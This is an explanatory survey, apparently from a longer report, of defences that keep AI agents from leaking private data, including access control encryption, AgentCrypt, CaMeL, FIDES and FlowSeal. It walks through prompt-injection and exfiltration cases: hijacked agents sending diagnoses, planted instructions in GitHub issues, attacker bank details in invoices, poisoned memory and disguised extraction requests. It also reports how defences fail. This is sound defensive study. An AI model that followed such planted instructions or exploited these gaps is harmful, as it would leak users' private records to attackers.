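The sanitizer is a bottleneck that everyone has to trust. Boschini and colleagues asked how much protection would remain without it. In their model, senders post ciphertexts on a public board, receivers read them there, and the two groups have no other way to communicate.

They concede that hidden signals can't then be completely prevented. They guarantee instead that if a sender gets a message to a forbidden receiver, anyone else who reads the board could recover it too. They also propose letting everyone check that ciphertexts are well formed. This would limit a hidden signal to very few bits per message, but it needs a new and largely unstudied kind of obfuscation.

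This guarantee could help a company looking for a spy, because an auditor could read the leak. It is poorly suited to protecting someone's medical records, since it ensures only that someone besides the attacker can also read them.

The model also assumes that sender and receiver share no secret in advance. An attacker who plants instructions in an email could include a secret code for the agent to use, and the guarantee would no longer apply. The original scheme doesn't have this weakness, because its security game treats the cheating senders and receivers as a single attacker who can plan in advance.

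### From papers to practice

Access control encryption does not appear to have been deployed anywhere, ten years after its invention. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Sanitizable Cross-domain Access Control with Policy-driven Dynamic Authorization*, say that existing schemes either need a secret sanitizer key or lack the flexible data sharing that practical use requires. Their design lets a recipient authorise additional readers without downloading and re-encrypting the data.

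The most likely explanation is that organisations have simpler ways to restrict sending. The NIST control in the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* mentions hardware that lets information flow in only one direction. A device that lets data into a secret network but not out prevents writing down through that connection, and does so without encryption.

### Two agents that aren't allowed to talk

Suppose someone uses one AI agent to read letters from doctors and another to shop and deal with strangers. The shopping agent is allowed to write to the health agent, but the health agent is not allowed to write back. An attacker hijacks both and tells the health agent to send a diagnosis to the shopping agent so that the shopping agent can publish it.

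If the sanitizer processes everything the health agent sends, the shopping agent gets only random numbers. This works even if both agents cheat, and nobody has to recognise the diagnosis in a reworded message. The timing and number of messages would still be covert channels unless the sanitizer published at fixed times and added dummy messages.

An ordinary proxy that blocks all traffic from the health agent to the shopping agent would do the same job as access control encryption with much less computation. Someone who runs their own proxy gains little from hiding the policy from it. Access control encryption makes more sense if an outside company runs the sanitizer for many customers and shouldn't learn which agents communicate.

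Access control encryption also requires recipients to have the right decryption keys, which airlines and online shops don't. A gateway could decrypt messages and forward them to ordinary websites, but then the gateway would be the permitted recipient and would need its own rules about where to send the decrypted messages.

The policy also has to account for intermediaries. If the health agent may write to a calendar agent, and the calendar agent may write to the shopping agent, a hijacked calendar agent can pass the diagnosis to the shopping agent. Bell and LaPadula's levels prevent this, because an agent that receives health data has to stay at the health level and can't write to the shopping agent. But under the same rule, a single agent that reads medical letters and orders shoes couldn't send the order to the shop.

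None of this restricts what a hijacked agent sends to a permitted recipient. If the health agent may write to a pharmacy, it can send the pharmacy the user's entire medical history, and the sanitizer will deliver it without being able to read it. An attacker who has obtained the pharmacy's decryption key can read it too.

Kim and Wu's scheme could narrow this gap, because it can be extended to check a message's content while it is still encrypted. Their example is requiring a supervisor's signature. A user could similarly limit the health agent to sending the pharmacy an eight-digit prescription number. A hijacked agent could still replace that number with eight digits of the user's phone number, but it couldn't fit a doctor's letter into a single message.

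## AgentCrypt: encrypting whatever an agent retrieves or produces

Access control encryption permits or blocks a message based on its sender and recipient, so it treats a health agent's note about opening hours the same as a diagnosis. AgentCrypt attaches the access rule to the data instead. Once an agent has read a diagnosis, only people who may read that diagnosis can decrypt what the agent writes.

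Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues at the bank J.P. Morgan set out this design in *AgentCrypt* (2025, last revised May 2026). Most of their examples involve an organisation's database with many readers. They assume that agents leak data, and that this often happens after an agent has accessed the data, when the agent writes to someone, shares its context with another agent or saves a note.

The design has three levels. At Level 1, agents exchange data without restriction. At Level 2, a tool encrypts each piece of data before a model receives it. At Level 3, the model can work with the data, and a fixed program around the model, called the wrapper, encrypts whatever the model produces.

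### A separate lock on every cell

For Level 2, every cell in a database needs a tag stating who may read it. In the employee database that Karthikeyan and colleagues built for their tests, all staff could see names, titles and departments. Only the employee could see their attendance record, while both the employee and the managers above them could see their salary.

When an agent requests a cell, ordinary code fetches the value and its tag, encrypts the value under that tag and gives the agent the ciphertext. The code uses Boneh and Franklin's identity-based encryption, with the tag in place of a person's name. The model can pass the ciphertext on but can't read it. In some tests, the user asked for every employee's salary. The agent could fetch them all, but only those of the user's direct reports became readable.

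In one of the paper's examples of an honest mistake, a patient called Aaron A. has his agent ask a specialist's agent for his diagnosis, and the specialist's agent picks the row for another patient, Aron A.

1. The tool fetches Aron's diagnosis and its tag, which names Aron and his doctor.
2. It encrypts the diagnosis under that tag. The model, still confusing the two men, sends the ciphertext to Aaron's agent.
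3. Aaron's key doesn't open it.

Aron's diagnosis stays private although the model chose the wrong patient and the wrong recipient. Aaron still has no diagnosis.

Level 2 suits an agent that only finds and delivers data, but it doesn't work for one that has to interpret the data, because the model can't summarise a letter or compare two salaries when it has only ciphertext.

### Who may read an answer based on two salaries

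At Level 3, the model can have the whole database unencrypted. The wrapper tracks every item the model reads and encrypts its answer under the intersection of those items' tags, so only someone allowed to read all of those items can open it.

Suppose Alice may see her own salary but not her colleague Charlie's. She asks the agent to return her salary if Charlie earns more than $100,000, and 0 otherwise. An unprotected agent might look up both salaries and comply. Alice would then know whether Charlie earns more than $100,000, even though the agent never told her his salary. With 18 questions like this, each halving the remaining range, she could find any whole-dollar salary below $262,144.

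If Alice and Charlie have the same manager, Dana, the intersection works out like this:

| Item | Who may read it |
|---|---|
| Alice's salary | Alice, Dana, the director |
| Charlie's salary | Charlie, Dana, the director |
| The agent's answer | Dana, the director |

Alice gets a ciphertext she can't open, whether it contains her salary or a 0. The wrapper only needs the list of what the model has read, so it doesn't have to do the harder job of recognising the trick in her question.

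The rule's simplicity also makes it strict. The wrapper can't detect whether Charlie's salary affected the answer, so Alice would be denied even a harmless answer if the model had read his record. In another of the paper's examples, two assistants arrange a meeting for their employers, and one says that a time is unavailable because of an appointment with a Dr Smith. The intersection rule would keep the doctor's name from the other assistant. But if the model had read the full calendar entry, the rule would also encrypt "Tuesday at ten doesn't work", and the assistants would never agree on a time.

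### Approved tools for averages and totals

The strict rule would make most statistics impossible. An average salary depends on everyone's salary, so only someone allowed to see every salary could read the average. AgentCrypt therefore allows approved tools whose results have a more permissive tag than the data they use. A student's own grade keeps that student's tag, but the class average gets a tag that covers the whole class.

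The benchmark's tools include sum, minimum, maximum and percentile. In one scenario, a clinical trial participant asks for the lowest compliance rate among all participants and gets 63.61. If the same person asks who had the lowest test score, the correct response is no output, because participants may learn overall statistics but not one another's details.

An approved tool has to be a fixed program, and it should also check which records the model gives it. If a hijacked agent could run the sum tool on Charlie's row alone and get a result with the permissive tag, it would learn Charlie's salary, bypassing the intersection rule. The tool should accept only a whole column, or refuse groups below a minimum size.

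Models sometimes select the wrong rows by accident. In one type of error in the tests, the user wanted a column's average, but the model selected only the row for the user ID mentioned in the question. Karthikeyan and colleagues report no privacy leak from these errors, but an attacker would select rows this way on purpose.

### An attacker who chooses the model's words

A benchmark tests only attacks that somebody has already thought of. Karthikeyan and colleagues argue that any score below 100% proves that a known attack works, and that even a perfect score gives little evidence about how a system would handle an attack designed for it. They therefore define security for the worst case, in which an attacker controls the model.

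The definition compares two worlds. In the real one, the attacker chooses which database entries it is allowed to read, receives them, and then writes the agent's input. It also makes all the random choices in the model's output. Language models usually pick each next word partly at random, so the attacker can push the model towards any answer it could give. The agent can fetch anything in the database. The wrapper still runs as written, and the attacker can't change it.

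In the ideal world, a simulated copy of the agent has to request entries from a perfect gatekeeper. The gatekeeper returns an entry if the attacker is allowed to read it and a blank if not. The simulated agent therefore cannot leak forbidden data, because it never receives any.

The system is secure if no efficient test can tell the real world's output from the ideal world's with an advantage of 2⁻ᵏ or more, where k is a security setting. If k is 128, that limit is less than one in 3 × 10³⁸. An attacker who controls the real agent's model can then learn no more from its output than from the gatekeeper.

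Alice's question shows how the two worlds can match. The simulated agent gets a blank for Charlie's salary, so it can't tell whether the answer should be Alice's salary or 0. But it can encrypt a meaningless number of the same length under the tag that Alice can't open. Without the key, she can't distinguish the result from an encryption of the real answer.

This is a much stronger kind of evidence than a test in which a model resisted 99% of attacks. But the published definition doesn't cover everything AgentCrypt does. Its gatekeeper returns only an entry or a blank, so covering averages requires a version that is also allowed to return approved statistics. The comparison also doesn't include response time, so it doesn't rule out a covert timing channel.

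### Calculating without reading

Level 3 can use homomorphic encryption when even the computer running the agent shouldn't see the data. This allows calculations on ciphertexts, and whoever has the key can decrypt the result.

The toy RSA key of 33 and 3 allows a simple version of this. The numbers 4 and 5 encrypt to 31 and 26. A server that has only these ciphertexts multiplies them to get 806, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 14. The owner raises 14 to the power 7, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 20, which is 4 × 5. The server has multiplied the two numbers without learning either of them or their product. Real RSA adds random padding, which prevents this, and even the toy version can only multiply. Fully homomorphic encryption supports any number of additions and multiplications, which are enough to build any calculation.

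In AgentCrypt, one agent picks a calculation and runs it on encrypted data. A second agent receives the result for the user. If Alice requests Charlie's record, the system delivers it encrypted under Charlie's key, so she can't decrypt it.

Calculating on encrypted data is very slow. On a cloud machine with four virtual processors, Karthikeyan and colleagues needed about 150 seconds to sort 50 numbers with CKKS, a homomorphic scheme for approximate arithmetic. An ordinary program sorts that many unencrypted numbers in microseconds. TFHE, another homomorphic scheme, took about ten times as long as CKKS for lists of 64. A 150-second wait is tolerable for a monthly salary report but not for an agent that makes dozens of such calculations in one conversation.

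Running a language model this way is harder still, but now possible. On 30 November 2026 the Belgian start-up Belfort Labs presented Bel-0, a chatbot that answers encrypted questions using Llama 3.1, a small Meta model with eight billion parameters. Volný's *Vznikla AI, která dokáže odpovídat na otázky, aniž by je přečetla* cites *Wired*'s figures that Bel-0 is about 70 times slower than the unencrypted version and costs over 600 times as much to run as a typical language model. A reply that normally takes five seconds would take almost six minutes. Because creating the keys takes about an hour, the public demonstration uses one shared key on the company's server, so Belfort Labs could still decrypt the questions.

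Running AI on encrypted data is becoming less expensive. Help Net Security's *Google’s open-source HEIR lets AI work with data it can’t see* (2026) describes free software from Google that converts existing AI models into versions that accept encrypted input. Its demonstrations include credit card fraud detection and private recommendations, which need far less computation than a chatbot.

CKKS also relies on structured lattices, but its components are usually much larger than ML-KEM's. NIST's confidence in ML-KEM therefore doesn't establish how well CKKS would withstand Anthropic's quantum algorithm.

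### Perfect privacy and 84% correctness

The benchmark has 914 scenarios. Karthikeyan and colleagues used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to propose several hundred situations based on American and European privacy laws for health, education, banking and personal data. The model also wrote the programs that filled the databases with records of invented people. The researchers checked the scenarios and data by hand. They modelled 12 further cases on real data thefts through AI agents.

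AgentCrypt preserved privacy in all 914 scenarios and produced the correct result in about 84% of them. It produced the correct result in none of the 12 cases based on real thefts.

Privacy and correctness can come apart like this because different components are responsible for them. The wrapper protects the data, but the model still has to understand the question, find the right table and choose a suitable tool. An experiment with encrypted databases broke the mistakes down:

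| What went wrong | Approximate share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong database | 5.5% | The model confused two financial databases with similar titles |
| Wrong rows or columns | 1.4% | It selected one person's row for an average |
| Wrong tool | 4.0% | It returned a sum when the user wanted a median |
| Failure while running | 3.5% | The agents took too long or exchanged too many messages |

None of these errors exposed protected data. With the databases divided between two agents, the share of wrong database choices rose to about 8%. At first, the agent with the clinical trial records answered questions about patients' allergies itself instead of passing them to the agent with the patient records. Showing the models the column headings fixed this for medical data but not for financial databases, where the headings also overlapped. A better model would probably make fewer of these mistakes,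 and the privacy guarantee wouldn't change.

In one of the real thefts, a developer asks an assistant to review the reported problems in a public software project on GitHub. One report contains planted instructions, and the assistant publishes information from the developer's private projects. With AgentCrypt, anything it published from those projects would be ciphertext, so the thief would get nothing, but judging by the 0%, the developer wouldn't get a correct review either. That failure is acceptable for a company's payroll, but a person whose assistant stopped working whenever a malicious email arrived would probably switch the protection off.

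*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports a similar result for another system. Attacks on three commercial models succeeded in 18.5% of trials without a defence and in none of 750 trials with every protection on. But those protections also blocked every legitimate request from a user or a tool for a privileged action.

The same paper also tested signed permissions based on HMAC, the keyed hash in macaroons, and described this as a check that the software worked, because a mismatched tag fails by construction. The security depends on the cryptography, a secret key and correct code. AgentCrypt's 100% score should be read the same way, because without the right key Aaron can't open Aron's diagnosis in any scenario. The tests are useful evidence that the researchers connected the parts properly, but the case for security against a new attack has to come from the proof.

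### Missing tags and wrong tags

AgentCrypt can protect only data that somebody has tagged. To test what happens without a tag, the researchers deleted tags from random cells in ten databases and sent 120 queries for those cells. Each time, the system stopped before returning any data and gave an error message that didn't depend on the cell's value. This is the right default, but many real systems treat untagged data as public.

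A wrong tag is worse because it doesn't stop the process. If a clerk types Aron's diagnosis into Aaron's row, the diagnosis gets Aaron's tag and AgentCrypt will deliver it to Aaron. Karthikeyan and colleagues leave the accuracy of tags to a separate review before the system runs, and they consider automatic tagging by language models an open problem.

A personal mailbox is harder to tag than a payroll database, which a company can tag one column at a time. A single email might mention a friend's divorce, a dinner reservation and a door code, and each should have a different group of readers. If the whole email gets the strictest tag, the agent can't tell the restaurant how many people are coming.

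Even when the tags are correct, an agent can send an authorised specialist a patient's entire history instead of one symptom, just as it can send too much to a permitted pharmacy under access control encryption.

### The wrapper and other ways out

The proof assumes that the wrapper is correct and that all the agent's output goes through it. At Level 3 without homomorphic encryption, the model has readable data, so one output channel that bypasses the wrapper would be enough to defeat the protection. In one of the paper's examples, the last in a chain of four software agents has a token for publishing code on GitHub and might confuse a private project called "payments-service" with a public one called "payments-sdk". The public would see only ciphertext if the wrapper handled the upload, but would see the code if the agent used the token through another tool. Superhuman's assistant had this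 kind of unprotected channel because its web search could contact any address.

It also matters who runs the wrapper. A bank protecting its own database can inspect and run the wrapper itself, but someone who sends personal records to a company's server has to trust that the company runs the promised wrapper unaltered. Apple's Private Cloud Compute addresses this with attestation.

Memory creates another gap, because the security definition covers only a single run, from one request to one answer. If an agent saves a note about Charlie's salary and opens it a week later, the wrapper must recognise that the note has Charlie's tag. Karthikeyan and colleagues describe a loan application that passes through five agents. If the last agent retrieves the wrong person's credit history because of an ambiguous name, the mistake can end up in the memories or logs of all five.

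*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, concludes that there is still no way to state a privacy policy for an agent's whole workflow and guarantee its enforcement throughout. AgentCrypt comes close for one exchange with a well-tagged database, but most personal agents do much more than that.

### After the authorised recipient decrypts

In the experiments with encrypted databases, the user gives their public and secret keys to an "output agent", which is itself based on a language model. This agent decrypts the result and uses it to answer the user.

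Suppose Alice requests her own salary and an attacker has hijacked her output agent. The database side correctly releases the number, because Alice is allowed to see it. But the agent then has the number in its context, and if it has an email tool outside the wrapper, it can send the number to the attacker. If planted instructions can also make the agent reveal the secret key, the attacker can decrypt any other ciphertext meant for Alice.

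The proof doesn't rule this out. It covers the agent that manages the database and assumes the attacker has all the permitted entries from the start, so it doesn't show that those entries stay secret. This is the most important limitation for the typical user of a personal agent, because they are permitted to read nearly everything in their mailbox.

It would be safer if a separate program held Alice's key and showed her the salary on screen, without a model seeing it. This works if Alice only wants to look at the number. If she wants an agent to enter it in a mortgage application, the agent could have that program fill in the field, much as 1Password fills in a password. But an agent that has to judge which mortgage she can afford needs to read the salary.

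Alice's own agent could also run inside a wrapper that keeps the salary's tag after decryption. The salary would then appear as ciphertext in an email to the attacker, and also in the mortgage application unless the lender had a suitable key and the tag named the lender as a permitted reader. Someone would have to add the lender to the tag before the agent sent the form. If the agent could add readers itself, an attacker who hijacked it could add them too.

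### What permitted answers give away

Even if every tag is correct and no agent is hijacked, an answer still reveals whatever a clever reader can infer from it. Karthikeyan and colleagues acknowledge this as the normal limit of secure computation, which hides the inputs but not the result.

Suppose Alice and Charlie are the only two people in a team, and Alice may see the team's average salary. The approved tool returns $80,000. Alice earns $60,000, so she can work out that Charlie earns $100,000. In the clinical trial, the lowest compliance rate, 63.61, is the exact figure for at least one participant, and anyone who knows which participant kept missing appointments can probably guess whose it is.

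Agents are good at this kind of deduction. Millstone and Akidau (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, tested a different enforcement point, which removes protected fields before the data reaches the agent. In four trials, the agent still reconstructed an exact protected value that had never been in its context and included it in its final answer. In another trial, an agent extracted information from the number of rows that matched a filter. For example, a count of employees named Charlie who earn more than $100,000 is either 0 or 1, which is the same yes-or-no answer that the intersection rule denied to Alice.

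Millstone and Akidau, of the data company Redpanda, therefore make only the realistic claim that removing a field keeps one value out of one run.

Karthikeyan and colleagues suggest adding differential privacy, which puts random noise into statistics so that no single person's record noticeably changes the published answer. This works better for larger groups. If salaries range up to $300,000, one person can change the average of 10,000 employees by at most $30, so noise of about that size would help hide anyone's salary without spoiling the average. In a team of two, one person can change the average by $150,000, and noise that large would make the answer useless.

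Random noise averages out over repeated questions, as with the altered incomes in Inrupt's planned assistant, so the system has to limit how much each person can learn in total. If Alice has one agent for her calendar, another for expenses and a third for reports, all their questions would need to count towards the same limit.

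## CaMeL and related systems: rules that follow data after an agent has read it

AgentCrypt's wrapper lists everything the model has read and encrypts the whole answer based on that list, so one private record can restrict access to an unrelated answer. Information-flow control can be more precise because each value keeps its own label. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues used this principle to build CaMeL, the agent system described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

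### Two models and an interpreter

CaMeL came out of Google DeepMind. It builds on an earlier proposal by Simon Willison, who wanted to keep the model that makes decisions away from text that strangers may have written. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how the parts fit together:

- **The planner** is a language model that sees the user's request and a description of the tools. It writes a short program to carry out the request.
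- **The quarantined model** reads emails, notes and web pages and answers questions about them. It has no tools.
- **The interpreter** is ordinary software that runs the program. It stores each result where the planner can't see it, labels it with its source and permitted readers, and checks the labels before every tool call.

Instructions planted in an email can still mislead the quarantined model, but they can't add a step to the program, because the planner wrote it before the quarantined model read the email. At most, they can influence which of the planner's alternatives runs. If the program books a room for a Friday meeting and otherwise sends a reminder, a forged date can make it take the wrong action.

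The design also improves privacy, because the company that runs the planner never receives the emails, and the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own computer.

### Sending Bob the document

Suppose Nora tells her agent to send Bob the document he asked for, and adds that his address and the document's name are in her meeting notes. Bob and a contractor, Carl, can edit those notes. The interpreter would label the values like this:

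| Step in the program | Result | Source | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the meeting notes | The notes | Nora, Bob and Carl | Nora, Bob, Carl |
| Ask the quarantined model for Bob's address | Bob's address | The notes | Nora, Bob, Carl |
| Ask it for the document's name | "Budget 2027" | The notes | Nora, Bob, Carl |
| Fetch the document with that name | The budget | Nora's drive and the notes | Nora, Bob |

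The last step is to email the budget. Nora's policy requires every recipient to be a permitted reader of everything in the message. Bob's address is on the budget's list of readers, so the email goes out.

If Carl has changed the notes to give his own address as Bob's, the quarantined model returns Carl's address. Under Willison's original proposal, the budget would then go to Carl. CaMeL's interpreter blocks the email because Carl isn't a permitted reader of the budget. If Carl had instead planted an instruction to email him Nora's whole drive, the instruction would have had no effect, because the program has no such step.

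### When a stranger may fill in the blank

Carl could change the document's name instead. If he replaces "Budget 2027" with "Salary review", Bob gets the wrong document. Every check still passes, because Bob is also allowed to read "Salary review" and Nora told the agent to take the name from the notes.

That mistake is merely embarrassing, but the same problem can cost money. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, give the example of an invoice that contains an attacker's bank account number. If Nora asks her agent to pay it, the plan is correct and the account number is where it should be. If the policy lets invoices set the account, the agent will pay the attacker. Otherwise, the agent can't pay any new supplier without asking Nora.

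The interpreter can also fail to label a value that depends on private data. Suppose a program sets a variable to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if a private letter mentions diabetes. If the letter doesn't mention it, the program never reaches the line that would attach the private label. The interpreter then treats the "no" as public, although it reveals that the letter doesn't mention diabetes. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that CaMeL's interpreter can miss such dependencies.

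### CaMeL in tests

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in a simulated office, bank, travel service and Slack workspace, with attacks planted in the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues divided its tools among several agents under a coordinating agent and tried 949 attacks on each of five models. They set no policies, so the results measure only how much it helps to keep untrusted text away from the planner.

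| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |

Flash Lite probably did well because it is a weak model that fails at most tasks, including malicious ones. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without help, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against relying on that. In a large competition, attackers who adapted to a model had some success against every leading model tested.

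The few attacks that got past CaMeL all succeeded because the coordinating agent copied text from a website into its instructions to the Slack agent, whose planner treated those instructions as coming from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues then sent instructions and data separately and had the interpreter reject any instruction that depended on a tool's output, after which no attack succeeded.

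CaMeL makes agents less useful, though. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, it lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL on the original AgentDojo. But the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 when it used SecureClaw, a competing defence.

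Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined came from planning too early. If Nora asks her agent to do whatever is on today's to-do list, the planner has to write the program before the agent reads the list.

CaMeL also needs more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median AgentDojo task took about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens (tokens are the word fragments that models process). Output grew far more for agents that operate a computer's screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), it rose from 13,120 to 456,105 tokens on 17 such tasks, while input grew by a factor of only about 1.6, though the total bill was still only $5.40.

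### FIDES: a planner that can't see the email

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), lets the planner choose its next step after each result instead of writing the whole program in advance. FIDES gives every value two labels, one for who may read it and one for whether it is trusted. If a tool returns something less trusted than what the planner has seen so far, FIDES stores it and shows the planner only a name for it, so the planner can, for example, forward an email without reading it.

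FIDES can then enforce two rules. The agent may take an action with consequences, such as making a payment, only if the decision is based on trusted information. It may send data only to people on that data's list of readers.

Sometimes the planner's next step depends on the content of an untrusted email. If Nora wants a calendar entry for any meeting that someone has requested, the planner uses a quarantined model to check for a request and restricts its output to "yes" or "no". After a "yes", the quarantined model extracts the date and participants, and the planner passes them to the calendar without reading them. An attacker can still cause a bogus meeting to be added, but can't use the yes-or-no answer to send the planner further instructions.

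Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They found that 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its rules switched off, and none with them on. The count of zero excludes three attacks that AgentDojo scored as successful, which the researchers excluded after reviewing them by hand.

The ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks, averaged over the four settings. Under rules based on labels, it completed only 42%, while FIDES completed 50%. With o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent under these rules grew from 8 points to 16. Newer models would probably do better still.

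Labeling data was easier in these tests than it would be in a real mailbox. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, and nobody has such a list for real attacks. They also left the restricted answers out of the tests because few tasks needed them, so the results don't show how safe those answers are.

The guarantee also doesn't stop an instruction in an email from making the quarantined model write an empty summary, which FIDES will then send to Nora's manager. Nor does FIDES prevent someone from inferring secrets from the order of the agent's actions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) warns that such leaks can be efficient, like the one in which an agent could reveal a phone number in ten page visits.

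### FlowSeal: leaks without planted instructions

An agent can also leak a secret to someone who disguises the request. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which Jane's agent knows Mark's mental health diagnosis and Mark's ex-wife, Emily, wants to find it out. Emily shares a page of true and false statements about Mark and asks the agent to delete those that don't match its records. The agent writes nothing about Mark, but only the true statements remain on the page.

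The researchers tried this on an agent whose prompt told it to verify who was asking and wait for Mark's consent, and it still leaked 75.6% of the sensitive items. The agent's rules covered requests for information, but this looked like tidying up.

Their own defence, FlowSeal, moves the check out of the agent's prompt:

1. The user, or software that reads existing access lists, registers each private record with its owner and permitted recipients.
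2. Ordinary code keeps track of which records the agent has read.
3. The code intercepts every attempt to write or share something. It allows trusted recipients and blocks blacklisted ones.
4. For anyone else, a separate language model compares the proposed text with the private records and answers "safe" or "blocked". It doesn't see the conversation in which the attacker made the request.

FlowSeal reduced the leak from Emily's trick to 2.3%. It also reduced the leaks from two other tricks, one from 52.2% to 0.5% and the other from 43.8% to 2.2%. The agent completed 72.4% of ordinary requests, compared with 44.7% under the prompt that required consent. Each run cost about 11 cents, up from 9 cents with no defence, and took 37% longer.

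These results are very good, but they don't show how FlowSeal would perform with a hijacked agent, because Shim and colleagues left prompt injection out of their study. They also criticise FIDES for leaving enforcement to the language model. This seems to be a misreading, because a fixed program checks FIDES's rules. FlowSeal relies on a model's judgement more than FIDES does.

| | CaMeL | FIDES | FlowSeal |
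|---|---|---|---|
| When the agent plans | Before it reads anything untrusted | Step by step, with untrusted text hidden | Step by step, with everything visible |
| What the labels record | Sources and permitted readers | Trust and permitted readers | Owner and permitted recipients |
| What decides an unclear case | A policy or the user | A policy, which can allow very short answers | A separate language model |

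### Who decides what may leave

Bob already had permission to read Nora's budget, but people often send a document because the recipient doesn't have access to it. If only Nora may read the budget, the rule that keeps it from Carl also keeps it from Bob, even though she asked the agent to send it to him. Somebody has to declassify it, which means deciding to release it despite its label.

An agent that never declassifies data soon can't do much, because its restrictions only accumulate. *APPA* (2026) describes agents that get stuck for this reason and proposes ways for them to recover under a policy instead of stopping. Some restrictions are unnecessary because they come from the labels of inputs that had no effect on the result. *Sightline* (2026) calls this "label creep" and tries to detect and remove such labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests labels that estimate how much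 an output reveals about the original data.

Strict rules can stop an agent from completing many tasks. When Girrens and Wang switched on the flow checks in their own system, the share of AgentDojo tasks it completed fell from 53% to 29%. The checks mostly rejected plans that used outside data in important actions, and many ordinary tasks require using data this way.

Nora could make each decision herself. CaMeL's interpreter tracks where every value came from, so its prompts could be more informative than most approval prompts. It could show her the document's name and the recipient's address, and warn her that the address came from notes Carl can edit. But people tire of such prompts, as the CaMeL paper concedes. Willison also doubts that ordinary users can write good policies, since he finds it hard himself after two decades of working on software security.

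A fixed rule could release only short answers. FIDES can label a "yes" or "no" as carrying one bit, and a policy can accept it on that basis. This limits how much information gets out but not how sensitive it is, since a one-bit answer can reveal whether Nora has cancer.

In FlowSeal, code guarantees that a check happens, but a model decides whether the answer is "safe" or "blocked". Shim and colleagues prove that no private record can reach an unauthorised recipient unless the model wrongly answers "safe". In one of the attacks they tested, 24.9% of items leaked with a checker that always answered "safe", compared with 0.5% with the real checker. With a checker that always answered "blocked", 1.3% leaked, but the agent completed no ordinary requests.

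The checker's most common mistake is to miss a paraphrase. Shim and colleagues also expect that an attacker could split one fact across several messages that each look harmless. The checker doesn't see the attacker's messages, but it reads the agent's draft, which the attacker may have influenced.

FlowSeal also withholds too much. In a test where Mark agreed to release his records whenever the agent asked, FlowSeal delivered only 32.7% of them, while four prompt-based defences delivered between 61% and 86%. This was mainly because the agent asked for consent less often with FlowSeal.

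A checker that misses one or two leaks in a hundred is probably good enough for dinner plans. For a diagnosis or a bank account number, it would be better to ask the user first. These questions would be rare enough that she might read them.

### Labels in an agent's memory

These rules can fail if an agent saves a summary of the data without its label. In an example from Girrens and Wang, an agent reads an attacker's invoice on Monday and stores the details. On Tuesday, the user asks it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". The agent gets the attacker's account number from its own memory, which looks more trustworthy than a stranger's email.

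*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) signs every memory entry and records which earlier entries it came from. The signature alone wouldn't help, because the agent did write the note about the invoice, so MemLineage also estimates how strongly each source influenced the new entry. If an untrusted source's influence is above a threshold, the new entry inherits the "untrusted" label, and the system refuses to base a payment on that entry.

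Repeated summarising can remove the label. In one of the paper's settings, the estimated influence starts at 0.9 and shrinks by 30% with each further summary, so by the fifth it is 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22. A threshold of 0.3 would mark the first four summaries as untrusted but not the fifth. A threshold of 0.1 would mark all five, but also more harmless notes.

MemLineage stopped all three kinds of attack in its authors' main test, which used scripted attacks instead of a live language model. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested it with real models in *SAFE-Mem*, using a benchmark of poisoned memories, and it performed much worse. With GPT-5.6-terra, MemLineage reduced the attacks' success rate only from 26.7% to 24.6%. The benchmark counts misleading answers as well as harmful actions, and MemLineage controls only actions. Li and colleagues were promoting a competing system, which reduced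 the rate to 2.6%, but their criticism is fair because a user can act on a misleading answer.

### Labels on somebody else's disk

Labels also need protection when they leave the agent's software. If Nora's records are on a storage company's server, someone there could change their label from "Nora only" to "anyone", and an interpreter that relied on the label would release the data.

Waye, Buiras and colleagues (2017) solved much of this problem for ordinary programs in *Cryptographically Secure Information Flow Control on Key-Value Stores*. In their system, Clio, a programmer writes rules about who may read or change data. Clio then picks the keys and cryptographic operations that enforce those rules on untrusted storage, so the programmer doesn't have to handle keys. Waye and colleagues proved the system secure and built a prototype.

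In a simple version for an AI agent, Nora's software might have a letter labeled "from the clinic, readable by Nora and her doctor". Before uploading the letter, the software would encrypt the text with a key that only those two can obtain, then sign the ciphertext and the label together. When the agent needs the letter, the interpreter would download it, check the signature, decrypt the text and reattach the label.

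The storage company can't read the letter, and if it edits the label, the signature no longer matches. It could still delete the letter or return an old version with a genuine signature, perhaps one from before Nora removed a former doctor from the list of readers. To notice this, her software would have to keep its own record of the latest version.

Once the interpreter has decrypted the letter, the rule has force only if the software keeps applying it.

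### What a wallet would have to supply

An agent like CaMeL would need the wallet to send, along with an access grant, a signed label with the data's source and permitted recipients. One label per file would often be too coarse. A hotel confirmation might contain both a passport number and the breakfast hours, and the agent should be able to tell a travelling companion the breakfast hours even if it may not share the passport number.

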